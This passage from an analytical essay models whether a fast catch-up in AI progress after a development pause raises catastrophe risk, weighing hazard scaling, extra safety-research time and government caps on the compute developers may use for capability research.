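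(1/*s* + *s*<sup>*α*−1</sup>) / 2

The table uses the average speeds after a two-year pause with *r* at 1. It leaves out the danger during the pause and any benefit from safety research.

| How monthly step hazard rises with speed | *b* = 1, speed 3.1 times normal | *b* = 0.5, speed 1.7 times normal | *b* = 0, normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*α* = 1) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1 |
| More than proportionally (*α* = 1.5) | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1 |
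| With the square of speed (*α* = 2) | 1.71 | 1.15 | 1 |

With normal chip growth, faster progress becomes more dangerous overall once *α* exceeds about 1.46. At half that growth, the threshold rises to about 1.65. Nobody has measured *α* for AI, so the evidence on chips can show how fast a catch-up would be but not whether it would be harmful.

Safety research could outweigh the added danger of a faster catch-up, even if danger rises steeply with speed. With normal chip growth, the milestone arrives almost 16 months late, which gives safety researchers that much longer to prepare. At the productivity Gan infers, the extra time would cut the danger at the milestone by about three-quarters, more than enough to cancel the 71% increase in the table's worst case. The faster catch-up would outweigh the extra time only if safety research were less than about two-fifths as productive as Gan infers.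 These estimates depend on lessons from older models still applying to stronger ones, which many people who value time with advanced models doubt.

Governments could also slow the catch-up directly by limiting how much compute developers use for capability research after the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates that after 12 months of normal growth, a developer could follow its original schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of the usual 50%. After 24 months, it would need only about 3%. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spent a year on safety research and then put all its spare compute into safety would face an 8% probability of catastrophe, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as expected. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

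Such a rule would make the overhang useful for safety work, but only if governments could enforce it. A developer restricted to 3% of its compute after a two-year pause could research four times as fast by breaking the rule and returning to its usual share. If chip growth had halved during the pause, the developer would need 12.5% of its compute to keep its original pace, and breaking the rule would only double its speed.
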